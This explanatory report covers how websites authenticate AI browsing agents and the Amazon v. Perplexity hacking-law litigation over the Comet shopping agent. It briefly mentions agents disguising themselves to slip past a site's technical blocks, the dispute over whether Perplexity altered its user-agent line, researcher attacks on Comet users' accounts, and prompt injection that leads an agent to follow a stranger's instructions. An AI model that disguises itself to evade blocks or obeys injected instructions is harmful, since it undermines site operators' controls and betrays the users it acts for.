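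Support has grown since then, and by April 2026 OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud service and Cloudflare itself were signing requests from their platforms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check OpenAI's signatures automatically. Vercel lets the agent through by default, while site owners using the other three can allow it in their settings. OpenAI encourages partner sites to admit verified ChatGPT traffic to their sign-in and checkout pages. Visa and Mastercard have also built their schemes for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*.

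### What a signature doesn't prove

If the traveller's agent signs its requests, the airline can tell which company's agent is changing her flight, but not whether she asked for the change. A thief who had stolen her password could give it to the same company's agent, and its requests would carry an equally valid signature.

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Web Bot Auth therefore doesn't establish delegation, because it doesn't show whom the agent is acting for. The login identifies the account, but isn't evidence that the account holder sent the agent. Web Bot Auth also applies only to web requests, so it couldn't identify an agent that telephones a bank.

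Leaving out the person is partly a privacy measure. If every user had a personal signing key, websites could use it to follow her from one site to the next. Meunier and Major therefore prefer keys that represent a company or a type of agent.

Balázs Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts signed requests in principle but argues that Cloudflare's version lets the company decide which agents get in and protects its business. The published draft doesn't require a site to use Cloudflare, though. The ticket company SeatGeek built its own check for ChatGPT agent's signatures, although it used Cloudflare's open software to find mistakes in it. Nemethi's worry still seems justified for most small sites, which won't do that work and will probably keep their provider's defaults.

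Signatures don't let a ticket seller enforce a limit of four tickets per person either. A thousand valid signatures from one AI company could represent a thousand fans or a single reseller with a thousand agents, so the seller needs to know something about the people behind the agents.

### Proof that a person stands behind the agent

In April 2026 Google introduced a test in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. Google Cloud says the aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable". CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* explains that the phone then confirms to Google's or Apple's servers that it is genuine. The code appears only when traffic looks suspicious or the situation seems risky. When it does, an agent's user has to step in, and scanning a code with a phone is probably more work than clicking a box. The scan shows that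 a genuine phone was used, but not that its owner approved the agent's action, such as buying four concert tickets.

Anonymous tokens would interrupt visitors less. Cloudflare has accepted one kind, Privacy Pass, since 2019. A visitor passes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, and an issuer gives her browser a batch of tokens. Later, the browser can give one to another site so that she doesn't have to take a new test. The cryptography lets the issuer approve a token without seeing its final form, so nobody can use the token itself to connect the two visits. But an issuer that has handed out 100 tokens can't cancel the remaining ones if the holder starts to misuse them.

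A newer plan, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), explicitly includes agents. Cloudflare is working on it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to TechSpot, sites with strong evidence that someone is a real person would issue her anonymous tokens. Her browser could then use them to show other sites that a human is involved, or that an agent is acting for one. Shopify's interest is partly commercial, since every extra test can lose a shop a sale. Search Engine Journal complained that the announcement was opaque and relied on jargon such as "personhood". The details matter because a token's reliability depends on how well the issuing site checked that the person was real. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the group plans to submit the design for standardisation.

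World, an identity company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes further and tries to establish that each user is a unique person. People get a World ID by having their irises scanned, and since March 2026 they have been able to let an agent use it. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that the agent can then prove it is backed by a unique person without revealing who that is.

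This would suit the ticket seller better than the other methods, because a thousand agents with the same World ID could share one limit of four tickets. A reseller might still pay people to lend him their IDs, just as abusers pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Jungco (2026), in *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*, says the tool is meant to verify that a human is authorising an agent's purchases. A lent ID is weaker evidence of authorisation, because its owner may never see the individual purchases.

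### The privacy objection

An iris scan is a lot to ask of people who want concert tickets, and they can't replace their eyes if the data leaks. Anonymous tokens avoid that problem, but Cloudflare itself describes a broader one. A system that can prove one fact about a visitor can prove others, and websites may begin to demand them. A website that accepts proof of a solved CAPTCHA today might later require proof that the visitor owns an approved device, which would shut out people with older phones or without an Apple or Google account.

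Google's QR code test suggests that the worry about locking out real people is realistic. PrivacySavvy's *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users* warns that people who have removed Google's services from their phones may be unable to pass, because the test depends on the phone.

Cloudflare replies that websites already restrict access in worse ways. They collect details of people's browsers without telling them, demand accounts, and turn away visitors on shared connections. A browser could show its user what a site wants her to prove, and could refuse excessive demands. Cloudflare also says that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser and still use the web. If access came to require approval from particular manufacturers, it writes, "we should stop." The company sells website protection and would probably benefit from the new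 system, so it may not be the best judge of when to stop.

Sites may also be able to control agents' traffic with less information about the agents' users. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site admit wanted agents and limit how many requests they make without tying a request to a particular sender. That could keep a news site from being overwhelmed, but a ticket seller would still need some way to stop one person from posing as a thousand customers.

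Cloudflare's reply is most convincing for sites that people visit without an account. Even there, a site may be able to link visits through cookies, internet addresses or timing, despite the anonymous token. The token protects little of the traveller's privacy when she logs in to her airline, because the airline then knows who she is. It also would not settle a dispute over a changed flight, because the airline would need evidence that she had agreed to the change, such as her signed approval.

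## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is using the account

A customer can let an agent use her Amazon account, but Amazon may object. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity under a federal anti-hacking law over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. An appeals court decided in August 2026 that Amazon would probably lose, because the customer is the one using the account and the agent is her tool. The decision depends on how Comet works, so it may not protect a company that stores customers' passwords and logs in from its own computers.

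### How Comet shops on Amazon

Suppose a customer signed in to Amazon asks Comet to find a cheap kettle. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Comet runs on her computer. Its agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the shop. Amazon's servers exchange data only with her browser.

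She doesn't have to search the shop, and she doesn't have to log in while her session is open. Her session cookie stays on her computer, though Perplexity may receive pictures of her account pages. The order looks ordinary to Amazon, so Comet has to make any extra check on the purchase. If the agent picks the wrong kettle, Amazon may charge her saved card.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after Comet's agent started shopping there. Perplexity could have identified the agent in its user-agent line, which would have let Amazon block it, but chose not to. Amazon still identified and blocked the agent at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the line.

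### From the complaint to the latest ruling

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out of its store while the case continued.

Judge Maxine Chesney thought it a close call but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's permission. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that under this ruling an agent may break the law even if the user has given it access to their account.

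The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

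Amazon then rewrote its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports the accusation that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* reported on 1 December that the latest ruling removed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads.

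Amazon still has to prove those claims. But the August decision might not apply to them, because it relied on evidence about a browser running on the customer's computer. If Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers contact the shop directly when someone uses the phone version, Perplexity loses its main argument for that version. It is also harder for Perplexity to argue that customers do the accessing when its own employees are involved.

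### What "access" means

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do,
3. obtained information that way,
4. obtained it from a "protected" computer, which covers practically any computer on the internet, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon cited the hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as its losses. The Ninth Circuit decided only the first point, because failing on any one point is enough to lose.

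The judges took their definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Under that definition, accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so they hadn't entered Amazon's system in the most obvious sense.

The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the agent to enter Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which includes people and companies but not software, so Smith calls the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A company can still break into a computer with a tool, but the judges concluded that the customer was entering Amazon's computers with the agent's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but on the evidence so far, that didn't amount to entry.

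Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the agent. The opinion should have addressed this difference more fully, because when a customer asks for a cheap kettle, Perplexity's model may choose the page, the kettle and which button to click. The opinion doesn't explain how much more control Perplexity would need before the access counted as Perplexity's rather than the customer's.

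The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words must mean the same thing in a civil case. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make such customers criminals.

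One of the judges, John Hinderaker, had asked at the June hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The court didn't have to answer that question because it treated the agent as a tool.

### The users who lent their logins to Power Ventures

Ten years earlier, the same court had decided a similar case the other way. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends, and it had the invitations sent as messages within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter.

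Power's users had agreed to this, just as Comet's users ask it to shop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as holding that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their logins. Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Chesney relied on this decision when she granted Amazon's injunction.

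Smith writes that the two cases differ "in several respects" but explains only one. In 2016 the judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it was authorized to. In Amazon's case the judges examined access first and never reached authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a more practical difference: Power's own systems caused the messages to be sent without going through a user's computer.

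The older decision still stands, so a company that does enter a website's computers can't rely on its users' permission once the website has told it to stop. The two services might feel much the same to a user, since in both cases she agrees to let a company act in her account.

### The same errand from the provider's servers

Suppose a shopper gives her Amazon password to an AI company, which stores it. Every Monday, a browser in the company's data centre logs in as her and reorders dog food while her laptop is shut. Amazon has told the company in writing to stop.

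| | Power Ventures | Comet on a computer | Dog food agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User provides | Access to her Facebook account | Her signed-in browser | A stored password |
| Website is contacted by | Power's systems | Her own browser | The company's browser |
| Website has objected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result under the CFAA | Power liable | Amazon likely to lose | Company probably liable |

The company's computer now sends the password and receives Amazon's pages, so it is hard to argue that only the shopper has entered Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung, also on the panel, suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. That describes the dog food agent better than it describes Comet. A court would probably find that the company had accessed Amazon's computers, then apply the rule from Power Ventures to decide whether the access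 was authorized. Amazon would still have to prove its losses and the other elements of its claim.

The company has a reasonable defence because the shopper owns the account and chose the task, and she is as likely to become an accomplice as a Comet user would have been. Its position would also be stronger if Amazon had never objected. In the Power Ventures case, the court accepted that Power could reasonably have thought the users' consent was enough before Facebook sent its letter.

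The example changes both where the password is stored and which computer runs the browser. If the company stored the password but filled it in through the shopper's own browser, the arrangement would resemble Comet. If she typed the password herself into a browser on the company's servers, as users of ChatGPT agent do, the company would store nothing but would still contact Amazon from its own machines. Under the August reasoning, where the browser runs seems to matter more than where the password is stored. For the shopper, the greater worry is probably that a thief might steal a large store of passwords.

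Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. This advice may discourage some companies from keeping passwords on their servers. But it also favours agents that work in the customer's everyday browser, with all its open sessions, over agents that use a separate remote browser.

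Amazon's complaint about Meta's Muse resembles the dog food example. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that Amazon blocked Muse because it appeared to enter the shop without authorization and store customers' credentials.

### What Amazon can still do

The August decision was about an injunction, so the court judged who is likely to win but did not settle the case. The court also ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, which leaves Amazon other ways to keep agents out.

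**Terms of service.** A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for customers. LinkedIn used this approach successfully against the data company hiQ. LinkedIn lost on the CFAA at the preliminary stage because hiQ was copying public pages, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

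A contract binds only those who agreed to it, however, so Amazon's most direct remedy is against its own customers. It can close their accounts, but then it loses their business. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed any Comet user's account. Banks that forbid agents in their terms face the same difficulty.

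**Other claims against the agent's maker.** Amazon could argue that Perplexity leads customers to break their contracts with Amazon (tortious interference) or that it interferes with Amazon's servers (trespass to chattels). Wilson Sonsini lists both among the claims the court left open, along with claims under federal rules against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted material.

**Technical blocks.** Amazon may still detect and block agents. Its engineers built a digital fingerprint of Comet from the browser's network traffic. The court didn't decide whether an agent that disguises itself to get past such a block violates the CFAA. Wu argues that it doesn't, because the customer's password still works and the block only restricts her choice of software. Amazon could reply that a technical block is much more like a locked door than a clause in its terms is. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme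 Court declined to say whether only technical limits count under the CFAA or contractual ones do too.

**More independent agents.** The judges also left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the agent enough to be the one entering, and they didn't say how much control that would take. A customer who asks for a particular kettle is clearly directing the agent. If she tells it in January to keep the kitchen stocked and it is still choosing products in June, the agent's maker is probably making more of the decisions.

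### The argument for a right to delegate

People have long sent others on errands, and it would be strange if a customer could ask her sister to order a kettle but committed a federal offence by asking software to do it. Wu builds on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that an account gives rights to its holder and to anyone acting as her agent. The helper's rights cover only the task. Under this view, a carer is authorized to use a man's account to order his prescriptions, but not to read his old orders out of curiosity.

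The courts give this view some support. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant broke his department's rules by looking up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the rules restricted only his purpose. In another Ninth Circuit case, the support company Rimini used automated tools to download the software maker Oracle's files for Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms prohibited the tools, but the customers were entitled to the files, and the court found no violation of California's hacking law.

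Wu proposes that courts presume an agent has its user's authorization, wherever its servers are, unless its maker uses the session for the maker's own purposes. The presumption would protect the dog food company as long as it only reordered dog food. If the company also used the shopper's session to collect prices for a market report, the presumption would not cover the price collecting.

This is a better test than asking which computer sent the request, because it depends on what the agent does with the account. But it is harder to apply, because Amazon can't see what the customer asked for. Wu expects the answer to come from server records and the evidence companies must hand over in a lawsuit. Small shops can rarely afford to sue. The test also doesn't fit prompt injection well. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is no longer doing what the customer asked, but it isn't serving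 its maker either.

Other groups worry about who else a broad hacking law could be used against. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court that users, not toolmakers, access Amazon, and it accuses large companies of using the CFAA to bully smaller ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that users have allowed to access their accounts. If a platform's objection to such a tool were enough for a hacking claim, the platform could also stop people from investigating it.

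### The argument for letting the platform refuse

A customer's permission covers her own account, but an agent's mistakes can affect other people. The friends who received Power's invitations hadn't agreed to receive them. A shop may have to handle unwanted orders, returns and fraud without knowing that an agent was involved.

Amazon's evidence of harm was thin, though. The company said the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the judges considered too abstract. Only one of its expert's examples of security risks came from a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks. Smith found only that the evidence didn't justify an injunction, not that Comet was safe. Researchers' attacks on Comet users' email and password vaults suggest that Amazon's general concern was reasonable.

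In comments below McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's clearly expressed wish. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. If only a tool's users are responsible for what it does, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue every broker separately. But he also expects website owners to claim more control than they need, and he worries that ordinary people could face legal trouble for not checking the rules of every site they visit.

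Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It is likely to earn nearly $84 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, much of it from sellers who pay to appear higher in its search results. Perplexity mocked the lawsuit on this point, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

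Amazon also has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says in Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* that US customers who shop with the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. Those customers may already have been bigger spenders. Wu notes that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to buy from other companies' websites, and that some brands have complained that they weren't asked first.

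Like the banks, Amazon has financial motives as well as security concerns. Those motives are a good reason not to let Amazon turn its objection to a rival's agent into an accusation of hacking, but they don't justify Perplexity hiding the agent. A customer can have the right to use an agent without the agent being able to pass as her. However, if agents identify themselves, Amazon could use that label to exclude every competitor, and the August decision doesn't limit this.

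The Daily Upside lists eBay and Kohl's among the shops that restrict agents, while Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy welcome them. When the outlet tried Muse on Amazon in October, the agent declined to shop there, so Muse users have to search Amazon themselves or ask Alexa.
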